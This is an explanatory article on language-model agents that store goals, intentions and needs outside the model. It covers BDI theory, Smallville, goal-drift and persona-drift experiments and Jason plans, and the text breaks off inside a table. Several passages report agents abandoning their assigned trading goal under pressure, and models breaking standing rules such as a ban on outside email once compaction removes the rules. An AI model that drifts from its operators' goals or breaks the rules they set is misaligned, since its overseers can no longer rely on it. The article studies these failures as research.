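# Explicit goals, needs and emotions added to language-model agents

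## What is added to the language model, and what steady behaviour means

A language-model agent is a program that calls a large language model repeatedly to choose actions and feeds the results back to it. Such agents write software, send email, make purchases and play characters in simulated towns. Most of them take their goal and personality from a written description that the program sends to the model. Some designs also keep external state, which consists of goals, intentions, needs or emotions that a program stores as data outside the model and updates as events happen. One family of these designs follows the belief-desire-intention (BDI) tradition, which developed in philosophy and artificial intelligence in the 1980s and 1990s. Another draws on the psychology of motivation and gives an agent needs, such as hunger or social contact, that rise and fall through the day. Designers usually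 hope that external state will keep behaviour steadier over many hours than a written description can.

A language model takes in a stretch of text, the prompt, and computes how probable each possible continuation is. Software then picks a continuation piece by piece. The context window limits how much text one call can handle. To turn this into a system that acts, builders describe a set of commands at the top of the prompt and connect each command to a piece of software, as van Lier and Muñoz-Gil explain in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (2024). In Coscientist, a system for running chemistry experiments, the model produced the word GOOGLE followed by search terms, which triggered a web search whose results the model could then use.

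None of these additions changes the model itself. Its knowledge is stored in numerical weights that are set during training, and using the model doesn't alter them. Bădică, Bădică and colleagues (2025), in *Contemporary Agent Technology*, contrast this with the expert systems of the 1980s, which had an operation for storing a new fact in a database. A language model has no such operation. If a user tells it that Google has a new chief executive, it will write that person a welcome email, but the next user's conversation starts without that information. Chatbots seem to remember only because software resends the earlier conversation, or notes about it, with every new message.

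At each step, an earlier event can affect an agent's choice only if a program has saved a record of it and put that record in the prompt. Bădică and colleagues therefore treat the context window as an agent's short-term memory and place long-term memory in stores outside the model. Once the history outgrows the window, the program must also select, shorten or discard parts of it, and a goal can be lost in the process like any other text.

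### Commitments and needs

The idea of storing intentions separately comes from philosophy. Michael Bratman argued that an intention is a distinct mental state whose main role is in planning, whereas many philosophers had taken it to be some combination of a desire and a belief. In *Two Faces of Intention*, Bratman (1984) notes that he can rationally want both to play basketball and to finish his paper today, knowing that he cannot do both, but that it would be irrational to intend both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) summarises the fuller account in his 1987 book, where intentions control conduct, inform reasoning about means, and are attitudes "which we are disposed to retain without reconsideration".

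In *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992), Bratman argues that people form plans instead of deciding everything on the spot because deliberation takes time and they need to coordinate with others and with themselves later on. In one example, he intends to fly home to San Francisco on Sunday evening and must work out how to get to the airport. His plan to meet an old friend rules out the afternoon limousine, which leaves a cab or a bus afterwards. If he learns that he cannot do what he intended, he has to reconsider. But if he arrives at a theatre and finds that tickets cost more than he expected, it may be reasonable to go in anyway, even if a fresh decision would have favoured the concert down the road, because reconsidering has drawbacks too. Philosophers still dispute how much of this rationality demands, and some of those cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy call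 the supposed requirements a myth. Software designers can avoid part of this dispute. Bratman conjectured that, for an artificial planner, it may be enough to choose the habits of reconsideration that work best in the long run and have the agent follow them.

*Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) had already turned the account into an outline for a machine. A filter discards options that clash with existing plans, so that the agent spends no time weighing them, and an override lets a clashing option through when it meets certain conditions. The override is hard to set because it must stop the agent from carrying on past a serious problem without reacting to every surprise, in which case the plans would save no thinking.

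Rao and Georgeff (1995), in *BDI Agents*, describe the agent model that gave the tradition its working form, with air-traffic management at Sydney airport as their application. A program that sequences landing aircraft receives wind readings from only some places at some times, so it needs beliefs, a picture of the world that it updates with each reading. It also needs desires, which are objectives that may conflict with one another. The wind may shift while the program is computing a sequence or while the aircraft are flying it. Decision theory would have the program choose again after every change, which uses up the time for acting, while ordinary software would carry out the old choice regardless. Rao and Georgeff therefore store the chosen course of action as a third component, intentions, and limit how often the program reconsiders it. The agent gives up each commitment when a termination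 condition is met. A "blindly committed" agent rejects any change of belief or desire that conflicts with its commitments, a "single-minded" one drops a commitment when its beliefs change in the relevant way, and an "open-minded" one will also drop it when its desires change.

The idea of giving agents needs comes from drive theory, which the psychologists Clark Hull and Kenneth Spence put forward in 1943. In this theory, a lack of food or water disturbs the body's balance and creates a tension called a drive. The drive grows over time and pushes the animal to act, and eating or drinking reduces it and restores the balance. This is a feedback loop, like a thermostat, so it is easy to program. The program can keep a number for hunger, worsen it every hour, and prompt the agent to eat when the number is far from its target. The systems Humanoid Agents and D2A work roughly this way.

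In the same year, Abraham Maslow's *A Theory of Human Motivation* (1943) gave a broader account, which rejected hunger as the model for all motivation. Maslow argued that people who have enough to eat start to want other things, and once they have those, they want others again. He called this ordering a "hierarchy of relative prepotency" (in a passage reprinted in Macmillan's psychology textbook), meaning that an unmet lower need dominates the higher ones. A programmer can use the hierarchy to decide which of several unmet needs an agent should address first, which drive theory leaves open. Illinois State University reports that the theory has been influential for more than 70 years but has very limited empirical support.

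### Where the shopkeeper's goal is kept

An agent that plays a shopkeeper might have to restock the shelves by six in the evening while customers come in, the supplier rings, and a neighbour wants to talk about the local election. There are three common ways to build such an agent.

The simplest design is a prompt-only agent, whose goal and personality exist only as text given to the model. For example, the prompt might contain a description of a friendly shopkeeper who must restock by six, a list of the day's events, and a request for the next action. The model's reply may be to phone the supplier or to ask the neighbour about the election. No other part of the program records the goal, so the program cannot detect at half past five that the shelves are still empty, and if the model writes that the restocking is complete, the program has no record to check this against.

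Another way is to keep the same prompt and have the model write under headings. Before each action it fills in a belief (the shelves are half empty), a desire (a full shop by six) and an intention (phone the supplier). These lines go into the history, where the next call can use them, which may well help. But the agent has little in common with Rao and Georgeff's beyond the vocabulary. An hour later the model can write "close early" under the heading for intentions, and the program will accept it without comparing it to the earlier line. Nothing makes the earlier intention resist change, which for Bratman was the point of having one. The extra writing is also a confound, because writing more before acting can improve an answer whatever the headings are.

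In the remaining design, a program stores the goal and decides when it has been met. The record might hold the goal, the deadline, a test for completion (forty items on every shelf), the current plan (order, collect, unpack) and an event that would reopen the plan (the supplier closes). The model still supplies the conversation and proposes actions, but the program counts the stock every hour and, while the count is short, puts the goal back into the prompt, whatever the model has written in the meantime. Nowaczyk (2025) makes the same division in *Architectures for Building Agentic AI*, where a generative model may propose beliefs and draft plans, while the surrounding program adopts, monitors and revises them under explicit rules.

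In practice the division is often less clear. A program that can count tins has no way to measure whether customers feel welcome, so it will probably ask the model and store the answer. The answer is still external state because it persists and code acts on it, but it relies on the model's judgement and can contain the model's mistakes. The label "BDI agent" can refer to either the headings or the stored record, so it helps to check what the program keeps between calls.

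### Three kinds of steadiness

"Steady" behaviour can mean keeping a goal, keeping a personality, or acting in a coherent sequence. An agent keeps its assigned goal if its actions continue to serve that goal until it achieves it or has good reason to give it up. Movement away from the goal is called goal drift. An agent keeps its personality if its manner, traits and self-description stay close to the ones it started with, and movement away from those is called persona drift. Experimenters have found both kinds of drift in prompt-only agents. A sequence of actions is coherent if each action makes sense after the ones before it. For example, a shopkeeper agent should not unpack the same crate twice or serve customers in a shop it has just locked. An agent can be steady in one of these ways but not another. The shopkeeper may stay in character, warm and talkative all day, without ever lifting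 a box, or it may fill every shelf by five but be curt with everybody.

Steady behaviour is different from human likeness, which many studies of these agents measure instead, often by asking raters how believable an agent seems. People procrastinate, forget and change their minds. An agent that finishes restocking at the same minute every evening for a month is very steady, but not much like a real shopkeeper. Raters could therefore score an agent as more human for straying from its goals, which a BDI module is meant to prevent.

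An intention is meant to keep an agent on its current task, whereas a need is meant to interrupt it. Suppose the shopkeeper's hunger crosses its threshold at four in the afternoon, and the needs module sends it off for a sandwich before it has opened the crates. This counts as a lapse in a test of goal-keeping, but the module would have failed if the shopkeeper had worked until six without eating. A needs module may therefore lower one kind of steadiness while doing what its designer wanted. A fairer test is whether the agent eats when it is hungry rather than at random times, and whether it goes back to the crates afterwards.

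### Generative Agents

Work of this kind commonly starts from Smallville, a simulated town of 25 characters. In *Generative Agents*, Park, Morris and colleagues (2023) ran it on gpt-3.5-turbo, a ChatGPT model that newer ones have long since surpassed. Each character begins as one paragraph of description. The paragraph for John Lin, the town's shopkeeper, describes him as working at a pharmacy, loving to help people and always looking for ways to make it easier for customers to get their medication. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil point out that this opening description also contains the character's given goals.

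Around the model Park and colleagues built a memory stream, a mechanism for reflection and a planner. The memory stream is a time-stamped list, in plain English, of what the character does and perceives. It soon grows too long for the prompt, so the program scores every entry against the present situation and passes on the best ones:

score = recency + importance + relevance

The program rescales recency, importance and relevance to run from 0 to 1 and weights them equally. Before rescaling, recency falls by 0.5% for every game hour since the program last retrieved the entry, or about 11% a day. The model rates importance out of ten when the entry is new, giving 2 to tidying a room and 8 to asking someone out on a date. Relevance measures how close the entry is in meaning to the current situation, using the cosine similarity between numerical representations of the two texts.

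Reflection starts when the importance marks of recent events add up to more than 150, which happened two or three times a day. The program gives the model the 100 latest entries and prompts it for the three questions they could best answer. It retrieves memories for each question, then prompts the model for general insights and the entries that support them. Insights such as "Klaus Mueller is dedicated to his research" also go into the memory stream, and later reflections can build on them.

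Planning keeps the sequence of actions coherent. When Park and colleagues asked the model at each moment what Klaus, a student, should do, without giving it a plan, he ate lunch at noon, half past twelve and one. Each lunch was plausible on its own. The planner has the model outline the day in five to eight chunks, then split these into hours, and then into stretches of 5 to 15 minutes. With a plan, Klaus had lunch at noon, worked in the library at one and took a walk at three.

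Smallville has no separate motivational module. It doesn't use numbers to represent hunger or loneliness, and its intentions don't come with conditions for dropping them. Plans are stored outside the model, as entries in the memory stream. But when something happens, the program prompts the model to determine whether the character should react, and if so, the model rewrites the plan from that moment on. Because the program relies on the model to keep or drop plans, Smallville gives some idea of what memory and planning can achieve without a motivational module.

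Park and colleagues ran an ablation, an experiment that compares the full system with versions missing some components, to see what each component contributed. After two game days, they interviewed the characters about themselves, their memories and their plans, and asked how they would react to hypothetical situations ("Your breakfast is burning!"). Versions of the agent without access to some or all of the stored material answered the same questions, as did crowdworkers who had watched a replay of the character's life and wrote in its voice. A hundred raters each ranked the five sets of answers by believability, and the researchers used the TrueSkill rating system to turn the rankings into scores.

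| Source of the answers | TrueSkill rating |
|---|---|
| Full system | 29.89 |
| No reflection | 26.88 |
| No reflection or planning | 25.64 |
| Crowdworkers | 22.95 |
| No memory, reflection or planning | 21.21 |

Every difference was statistically significant except the one between the crowdworkers and the version with nothing. Park and colleagues put the gap between top and bottom at eight standard deviations. This is misleading because the standard deviation here is TrueSkill's uncertainty about each rating, which shrinks as more raters take part. The full system still has a solid advantage. At TrueSkill's default settings, the ratings imply that its answers would beat those of the version with nothing about 93 times in 100, and those of the version without reflection about 69 times in 100.

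Access to observations alone adds 4.43 points. Adding plans contributes only another 1.24, the smallest step, even though planning was what stopped Klaus from eating three lunches. Interviews are a poor way to detect that kind of error. All the versions answered from the record of the same two days, which the full system had produced. Park and colleagues chose this because separate runs would have diverged and been hard to compare. They argue that it probably understates the differences, since the reduced versions would have acted differently over the two days. That seems likely, but the reduced versions never ran the town, so the experiment compares their answers about conduct without testing the conduct itself. The crowdworkers' score is also odd if believability means being like a person, because the crowdworkers were people and scored below every version that had its memories.

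The free run of the town is better evidence about steadiness, though it had no comparison group. One character, Isabella, began with an intention to hold a Valentine's Day party at her café. She invited guests and found help with the decorations. By the end, twelve other characters had heard about the party, and five of them turned up at the right place and time. Her goal lasted two days with only memory and planning to support it. Her personality was less steady. Other characters kept suggesting additions, such as a Shakespeare reading or a networking event, and she rarely said no. Eventually she described herself as very interested in literature. Park and colleagues suspect that instruction tuning, the training that makes a model follow requests, had made the characters too agreeable.

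Seven of the invited characters stayed away. When Park and colleagues interviewed them, three cited other commitments, and four expressed interest in the party but had made no plan to go. Another character, Tom, recalled in his interview that he was supposed to discuss the election with Isabella at the party, but was unsure whether there was a party. In Smallville an invitation was one memory among many. The model sketched each new day from summaries of the character and the day before, so an invitation that dropped out of those summaries was unlikely to get into the plan. A program that stored each accepted invitation as an intention could have raised it again on the morning of the party.

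## Goals and personality held only in the prompt

When an agent's goal and personality are held only in the prompt, its program usually sends their description with every model call, at the top of a history that grows with each step. How closely the agent follows that description depends heavily on the model. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Li and colleagues in which copies of LLaMA-2-70B talking to each other drifted significantly from their personas within eight rounds. Newer models are much better at keeping a goal when people argue against it, but they still drift under other conditions. A module that stores goals or needs outside the model has to do better than a newer model with a well-written prompt.

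### Two explanations for drift

One explanation is that the prompt has less effect as the text after it grows. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which compute each new token (a word or piece of a word) from a weighted mix of the earlier ones. These weights, called attention, add up to one. If a model spread its attention evenly, a prompt of P tokens followed by t further tokens would receive

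share = P / (P + t)

A 500-token description would get half of the attention after 500 tokens of events, and about 1% after 50,000.

Real models don't spread their attention evenly, so Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, measured how long a prompt's effect lasts. Xiang gave a model two different prompts, followed each with the same human-written passage, and compared the model's internal activations at matching points in the passage. Any remaining difference had to come from the prompts. In trained models it shrank roughly in proportion to t^(−α), with α between 0.55 and 0.7, so ten times as much text left between a fifth and a little over a quarter of the difference. Xiang also proved an upper limit for a model with L layers, under some conditions on its architecture and activations:

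difference ≤ C × P × (L + ln t)^(L−1) / t

The 1/t comes from the prompt's shrinking share of attention. The logarithm allows for relay, in which later tokens pass some information from the prompt to the tokens after them. In trained models the constant C is so large that the limit is uninformative at the lengths Xiang measured. The measurements cover models of at most 1.5 billion parameters reading about 2,000 tokens, so they show that the mechanism exists but not how much it matters in a large model. When Xiang raised the attention on an instruction, models followed it more closely but also began to repeat it in their answers.

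Xiang's passages were unrelated to the prompts, whereas an agent's goal has already shaped its history. If a shopkeeper agent phoned the supplier at three o'clock, the call is still in its context at four and makes further restocking more likely, even if the original description now has little direct effect. The history helps only if the earlier actions were right.

The other explanation is self-conditioning, in which models continue the patterns in their context, including their own mistakes. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) tested this with a task that needs no planning, looking up numbers in a dictionary and keeping a running sum. According to the summary in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), errors in the history caused further errors regardless of the model's size, but the effect disappeared when models reasoned at length before answering. Prompting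 the model to check its own work did not fully solve the problem. In the 2025 paper, showing the model only its most recent turns helped, but that is possible only when a task doesn't depend on anything older.

Dilution fits poorly with the results of Vending-Bench, in which agents run a simulated vending-machine business for more than 20 million tokens. According to *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, capable models make a profit in most runs, but every model has some runs where it falls into a loop and rarely recovers. These failures don't clearly correlate with how full the context window is.

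### A trading agent under pressure

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, built a test in which an agent cannot serve two goals at once. The agent manages the portfolio of a fictional firm, Apex Capital. Its system prompt, which holds its standing instructions, gives it one of two goals, either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invests in. Every quarter it receives new prices and a budget, and buys or sells shares with simulated tools. Some stocks serve one goal and the rest serve the other, so its purchases show which goal it is pursuing.

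Over 30 quarters, the program adds four kinds of pressure. It shows the agent news of the fund struggling or its competitors succeeding, sends emails from dissatisfied stakeholders and staff, and interrupts with technical questions on unrelated topics. Once the agent has started to drift, it also shows news praising the new strategy. No message directly orders the agent to change its goal. The drift score compares the run with an undisturbed one:

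drift = (share of budget put into goal-serving stocks without pressure) − (the same share under pressure)

If the agent puts 80% of its budget into the right stocks without pressure and 60% with it, the score is 0.2. Negative results count as zero, and the researchers averaged over 20 runs.

All four models drifted under the weak wording, which only stated the goal. Scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the goal was profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 when it was low emissions. The strong wording nearly eliminated the drift. For the profit goal, it added "your one and only goal is to maximize profits" and an instruction to ignore emissions completely. The low-emissions goal had equivalent wording.

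The two more capable models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, drifted most under the weak profit prompt, with scores above 0.9, while Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini scored between 0.5 and 0.6. This suggests that drift doesn't come only from losing track of the goal. A human portfolio manager who kept getting emails from worried stakeholders might well conclude that the job had changed, and the weak prompt doesn't rule that out. Some of the measured drift may therefore reflect a reasonable reading of a vague instruction. The strong wording removes this ambiguity by making the agent "blindly committed" in Rao and Georgeff's sense, though no code enforces the commitment.

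Strong wording was less effective when the agent had to change course. In another version of the test, the agent first pursued profit as a temporary means to an end. It then had to recognise that this phase was over, return to cutting emissions, and sell its high-emission stocks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 such runs, some with a first phase of over 90,000 tokens. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters. All the models were worse at selling old stocks than at choosing new ones.

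Arike and colleagues used this version to compare the two explanations for drift. To test distance, they replaced the first phase with one long message that repeated a single token, keeping the goal equally far back in the context. Drift was mostly much lower than after a real first phase. To test pattern-matching, they kept the user's messages but replaced the agent's actions and replies with random strings. Drift then increased with the number of these examples, and tended to be higher in the models that had drifted more in the original test. Arike and colleagues call this evidence only suggestive, because most of the correlations were not statistically significant. Another problem is that a model that copies random strings can't operate the trading tools, so it gets the maximum drift score without having adopted another goal.

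### Drift taken over from another agent

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the trading test in March 2026 with models from 2025 and an even more explicit prompt. GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini, Qwen3-235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 held to the profit goal for 30 quarters under pressure, with only minor fluctuations. Only GPT-4o-mini, which they included for comparison, still drifted.

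The researchers then had each newer model spend ten quarters continuing a 30-quarter transcript in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted. The system prompt still stated the profit goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally drifted further. The versions of Gemini and Claude that reason before answering usually identified the right goal but had trouble carrying it out. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently recovered. In another transcript, GPT-4o-mini had been given a temporary goal for 32 quarters and had failed to drop it afterward. Only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to zero drift when continuing this transcript.

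The score in this study measures how the money is currently invested, so a model that inherits the wrong portfolio starts with a high score and has to sell stocks to lower it. After the temporary goal, most models put each new budget into the right stocks but neglected to sell the old ones, which the goal also required. GPT-5-mini had a similar problem after the first transcript, and recovered consistently only when told explicitly in the prompt that the budget included stocks it already held.

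In another experiment, each model traded for profit for 15 quarters, and then the researchers rewrote the system prompt to make low emissions the goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept trading for profit. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately, and the reasoning version of Claude also did well. Many designs with external state change an agent's behaviour by changing the text of its prompt, but with some models the history can outweigh the new text.

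The effect also depends on the task. Menon and colleagues built a simulated emergency room in which the agent had to place insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, while deaths and messages from the administration pushed it to rank patients by severity. When models took over from a GPT-4o-mini agent that had given in to this pressure, only Qwen3-235B still showed notable drift. This may be because sorting a queue is simpler than managing a portfolio, but the models' existing biases about whom to treat first may also have affected the results. Both simulations involve two clearly opposed goals, while most real agents face less obvious trade-offs.

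### Personality in long conversations

Training also gives models a personality, that of a helpful assistant, which can drift even when the prompt assigns no character. *ContextEcho* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studied this drift in programming sessions donated by volunteers. The researchers copied a session at various points, asked the copy an unrelated question, such as which programming language it liked best, and then discarded the copy so that the question could not affect the rest of the session. Deep into a session, a model might answer "Python" and praise it, whereas in a fresh chat it might say that it has no preferences. A judge model scored each answer from 0 (drifted) to 3 (fully assistant-like), and the researchers compared these scores with those for answers given after meaningless filler of the same length.

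They tested 23 models on one session with 9,643 agent steps. In 17 of them, the real session lowered the score by at least 0.30 points more than the filler did. Claude Haiku 4.5's score dropped by 0.83, while Claude Opus 4.1's hardly dropped at all. The shift appeared early and didn't grow with length. Shuffled parts of real sessions, or parts of an unrelated session, had a similar effect. This suggests that the style of the surrounding text caused the shift, which fits pattern-matching better than gradual dilution. All the models read a transcript from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, so most of them were reading another model's history, as in the takeover experiments.

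The size of the effect is uncertain. When Ding and colleagues extended the study to 57 sessions, with Claude Sonnet 5 as the main model, the average drop was only 0.165 points. Scores from judge models in five families conflicted on whether there was any drop, but were consistent on which models drifted more than others. Newer models are not always steadier. In tests from September 2026, Claude Opus 5 dropped by 1.20 points, while GPT-6 barely changed.

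Long sessions often go through compaction, in which the program replaces older parts of the history with a summary to save space. Removing the text that caused the drift did not generally restore the original personality. Across 169 compactions, drift barely changed on average (−0.03 points).

A short restatement of the persona had a much larger effect. Ding and colleagues inserted an exchange of about 78 tokens that told the model it was an AI assistant without aesthetic preferences and gave an example of a tersely formatted answer. Nearly all models then scored near the top of the scale. But the reminder nearly supplies the answer to a question about favourite programming languages, which makes the result less impressive. Scores also rose to the top for models that had hardly drifted, and on tests of output format, a similar exchange without any persona worked just as well. The restatement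 probably makes models more compliant in general.

How far a model drifts from its assistant persona also depends on the topic of conversation. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) recorded the internal activations of three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) while the models behaved normally and while they played 275 different roles. The difference between the average activations in the two conditions gave a direction for measuring how assistant-like each later response was. In conversations of up to 15 turns, the models stayed close to the assistant persona when they helped with code or writing, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI.

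The position of a model's response depended mostly on the user's latest message, which accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in position but only about 10% of the variation in how far the response had moved since the previous one. Much of the apparent gradual slide in a therapy conversation may come from the user's messages becoming more emotional.

Lu and colleagues also tried activation capping, which raises the assistant component of the model's activations whenever it falls below a set level. This cut harmful responses to role-play attacks by nearly 60% without hurting performance on four standard benchmarks. The method requires access to the model's activations. It would probably also make an agent worse at playing a shopkeeper, because it pulls the model towards the default assistant.

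A conversation partner can also change an agent's style. Ko and Geiping paired different models in 20-turn debates and found that their styles converged unequally. Claude Haiku strongly influenced its partners, while GPT-4.1 nano was especially easy to influence. Similarly, Isabella in Smallville took on her neighbours' interests over two days of conversation.

### Personas and rules missing from the context

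Some apparent drift comes from a fault in the surrounding program. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (Fraile Navarro, 2026) examines Paul, a personal agent that ran on Claude Opus 4.5. Besides talking to its user, Paul received "heartbeats", scheduled messages that prompted it to check for anything that needed attention. One day it answered an ordinary greeting by referring to Paul as someone else.

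The failure occurred because the program sent the persona when it started a session but left it out whenever it resumed one. The conversation history was still complete. Fraile Navarro had first suspected that the repetitive heartbeats gradually displaced the persona, but the failure never occurred in 46 tests with the persona in the system prompt, including an exact replay of the incident.

In the main experiment, 37 of the 40 sessions that included the persona only at the start failed, compared with none of the 20 that included it in every call. One heartbeat was enough to cause the failure, and fifteen made it no more likely. Restoring the persona worked in every session in which Fraile Navarro tried it. The conversation history could also keep the agent in character for a while. It did so in all 20 tests in which a conversation full of details about Paul came before the first call without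 the persona.

The failure can be hard to notice because the agent sometimes went back to chatting normally after the user contradicted it. When Fraile Navarro asked 18 of these apparently recovered agents whom they were talking to, only one answered as Paul, compared with all 17 agents that still had the persona in the prompt. Fraile Navarro devised the scoring scheme for those counts after seeing the answers, but the original scheme gave a similar result (0 of 18 against 15 of 17). The study tested only one model and one agent program.

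Compaction can cause a similar loss when an instruction is part of the conversation. In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) gave seven models standing rules, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company, and later asked them to do something the rules prohibited. No model broke a rule that was still in its context. After compaction, they broke the rules in 30% of cases. Rules survived when they were in a system message that the program did not compact. The part of the prompt that holds a goal or persona therefore matters, and a program can control that without a motivational module.

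### How far reminders help

Many programs repeat the goal at intervals. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Drift No More?* with small and medium-sized open models playing customers of an online shop or an airline. They measured drift by how far a model's word probabilities differed from those of GPT-4.1, given the same goal and conversation. The difference levelled off after a few turns, and reminders at turns four and seven reduced it. For Llama 3.1 8B, the estimated long-run level fell from 20.4 to 17.6.

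These results are encouraging but limited. The conversations lasted only about ten turns, and a model can word things differently from GPT-4.1 while still pursuing the right goal. Part of the evidence that drift corrects itself is that high drift values tended to be followed by lower ones, but random measurement error alone would produce some of that pattern.

Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026), in *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, ran a larger comparison with recent models: GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.6 35B. In each of 1,200 conversations of 28 turns, one of these models played a student with moderate or severe ADHD telling a friend about the school day. After every four turns, four judge models rated the latest exchange on 18 symptoms from a clinical questionnaire, for a total score between 0 and 54.

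The researchers varied the timing and content of the reminders. On the fixed schedule, the program inserted a reminder after the second, fourth and sixth ratings. In the other conditions, it inserted one only when the score had moved about 4.3 points or more from the first rating. The reminder was either the full persona or two sentences telling the model to remember it. In a further condition, a separate model compared each symptom's current rating with its first and wrote a short instruction about what to correct.

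| Reminder | Average score at first rating | Average score at last rating | Reduction in rate of decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5 | 7.6 | – |
| Two sentences, fixed schedule | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| Two sentences, after drift | 26.6 | 10.6 | 27% |
| Full persona, fixed schedule | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Full persona, after drift | 26.2 | 12.9 | 38% |
| Specific correction, after drift | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

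Every kind of reminder helped, but none stopped the decline. The percentages cover only the period after the second rating, when reminders could begin to work, and scores had already fallen considerably by then. Giving reminders only after drift had no overall advantage over giving them on a fixed schedule, even though it usually led to more reminders. Repeating the full persona worked somewhat better than the two-sentence reminder. Each reminder was present for only one reply, and scores tended to fall again between reminders.

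It isn't clear how much of the decline is a loss of character. The judges saw only the latest four messages, and a real student who has already described losing their homework may not mention it again ten minutes later. Without a human comparison, we can't tell how much a real student's score would fall.

The specific corrections did by far the best, but they go beyond ordinary prompting. The program stored a target for each symptom, measured the current value, and gave the model a new instruction when the two were too far apart. This is external state as defined here, and it works much like a module that stores hunger and sends the agent to eat. The result therefore favours such modules, but the corrections addressed the same 18 symptoms that the judges scored, which is close to teaching to the test. The method also needed an extra model to write the corrections, and Leins and colleagues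 did not test its parts separately.

A simpler remedy changes only the labels in the history. In conversations between two models, an agent can mistake its partner's lines for its own and start to imitate them. The program in *SPASM* (Luo and Laban, 2026) stored no goals, needs or emotions, but labeled each line as coming from "self" or "partner", depending on which agent was about to speak. This reduced persona drift on all three models tested and eliminated the imitation in the conversations that people checked.

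### The baseline for a module

A goal module that only protects an agent against persuasion has little left to improve. Models from 2025 with an explicit prompt already score zero in the trading simulation, so that test could not show a benefit. GPT-4o mini with a one-line goal would be too easy a baseline to beat. There is more room for improvement when the agent's history conflicts with its current goal, because the agent has taken over another agent's work, has just finished a temporary task, or has received a new goal. A program that compared the portfolio with the goal every quarter could have flagged the stocks that the models failed to sell. But if it only wrote the goal into the prompt again, some models might not change their behavior, as happened when Menon and colleagues replaced the goal.

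For personality, a fair baseline would be a current model that receives its full persona in the system prompt with every call, a restatement every few turns, and a clearly labeled history. This adds little overhead and requires no stored needs or emotions. Judging by Leins and colleagues' results, such an agent might still lose about half of its visible traits over 28 turns, so a module could still improve on it considerably. The restatements should also be as frequent as the module's own messages, because every message about an agent's needs or intentions also reinforces its persona.

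## BDI programs that call a language model

In some designs, a conventional BDI program controls the agent and calls a language model only for limited jobs, such as judging whether a plan suits the situation. The program stores the goal, so the model doesn't have to keep track of it as the history grows. *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (Agiollo and Omicini, 2025) reports that researchers propose dozens of frameworks every year that combine BDI agents with machine learning. The survey also includes agents that weren't described as BDI if their parts correspond to those of a BDI agent. The three systems below correspond much more closely, because each has a working BDI interpreter.

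Many programmers write BDI agents in AgentSpeak, a language Rao introduced in 1996. Jason is an open-source interpreter for an extended version of it.

### How Jason runs a plan

An AgentSpeak agent has a belief base, which is a list of facts, and a library of plans that a programmer wrote in advance. Each plan has a triggering event, a context (the conditions under which it applies) and a body of steps. The shopkeeper's library might include this plan:

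```
+!restocked : short(Item) & open(supplier)
    <- phone(supplier, Item); !unpacked(Item); ?restocked.
```

The plus sign indicates an addition and the exclamation mark indicates a goal, so the plan responds to the new goal of having restocked shelves. The context, which follows the colon, requires that some item is short and that the supplier is open. The body contains an action (phone the supplier), a subgoal (get the item unpacked) and a test, marked with a question mark, that checks whether the belief base now contains "restocked". A stock counter would add that belief once every shelf held forty items.

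Suppose the goal arrives at three o'clock. Jason runs the following cycle over and over:

1. It updates the belief base from the agent's sensors, which report that the beans are short and the supplier is open. It adds any changes to a list of events, which also holds new goals.
2. It picks one event, in this case the new goal, and finds the plans with a matching trigger.
3. It checks the contexts of those plans against the belief base. The restocking plan applies, with beans as the item.
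4. It picks one applicable plan and adopts it as an intention.
5. It picks one of the agent's intentions and runs the next step, in this case the phone call.

An intention in Jason is a stack of partly finished plans. After the phone call, the subgoal of unpacking the beans creates an event, and Jason puts the plan it chooses for that event on top of the restocking plan. When the unpacking plan ends, the restocking plan continues from where it stopped. If a customer comes in, that event starts a separate intention, and Jason can alternate between the two intentions without losing its place in the restocking plan.

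*Programming Declarative Goals Using Plan Patterns* (Hübner, Bordini and Wooldridge, 2006) describes how Jason handles plan failure. A plan can fail because an action fails, a test finds no matching belief, or no plan applies to a subgoal. For example, no plan applies to unpacking if the delivery is late and the only plan for it requires the beans to have arrived. Jason then suspends the intention and creates a goal-deletion event, written `-!restocked`. The programmer can write a plan for this event, and the simplest one sets the same goal again.

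That would keep the shopkeeper trying, but starting over doesn't undo earlier actions, so the shopkeeper would phone the supplier again and order a second batch of beans. A more careful plan would cancel the first order or wait for the van. If the library has no plan for the deletion event, Jason discards the event and the suspended intention with it. Storing an intention therefore doesn't make an agent persistent unless a programmer also writes rules for what to do after a failure.

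### Commitment and reconsideration

Rao and Georgeff applied their commitment strategies only to intentions, because an agent has no direct control over its beliefs and desires. Hübner and colleagues showed how to build these strategies from ordinary AgentSpeak plans. A programmer names the strategy, and a preprocessor adds the necessary rules.

All these strategies rely on a test like the one at the end of the restocking plan. Without this test, Jason would mark the goal as achieved once the steps had run, even if the supplier had delivered empty crates.

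| Strategy | Rules that the preprocessor adds | When the shopkeeper stops restocking |
|---|---|---|
| Blind | Set the goal again after a failure or when no plan applies | The shelves are full |
| Single-minded | Also drop the goal if a stated belief shows that it is impossible | The shelves are full, or the supplier has gone bankrupt |
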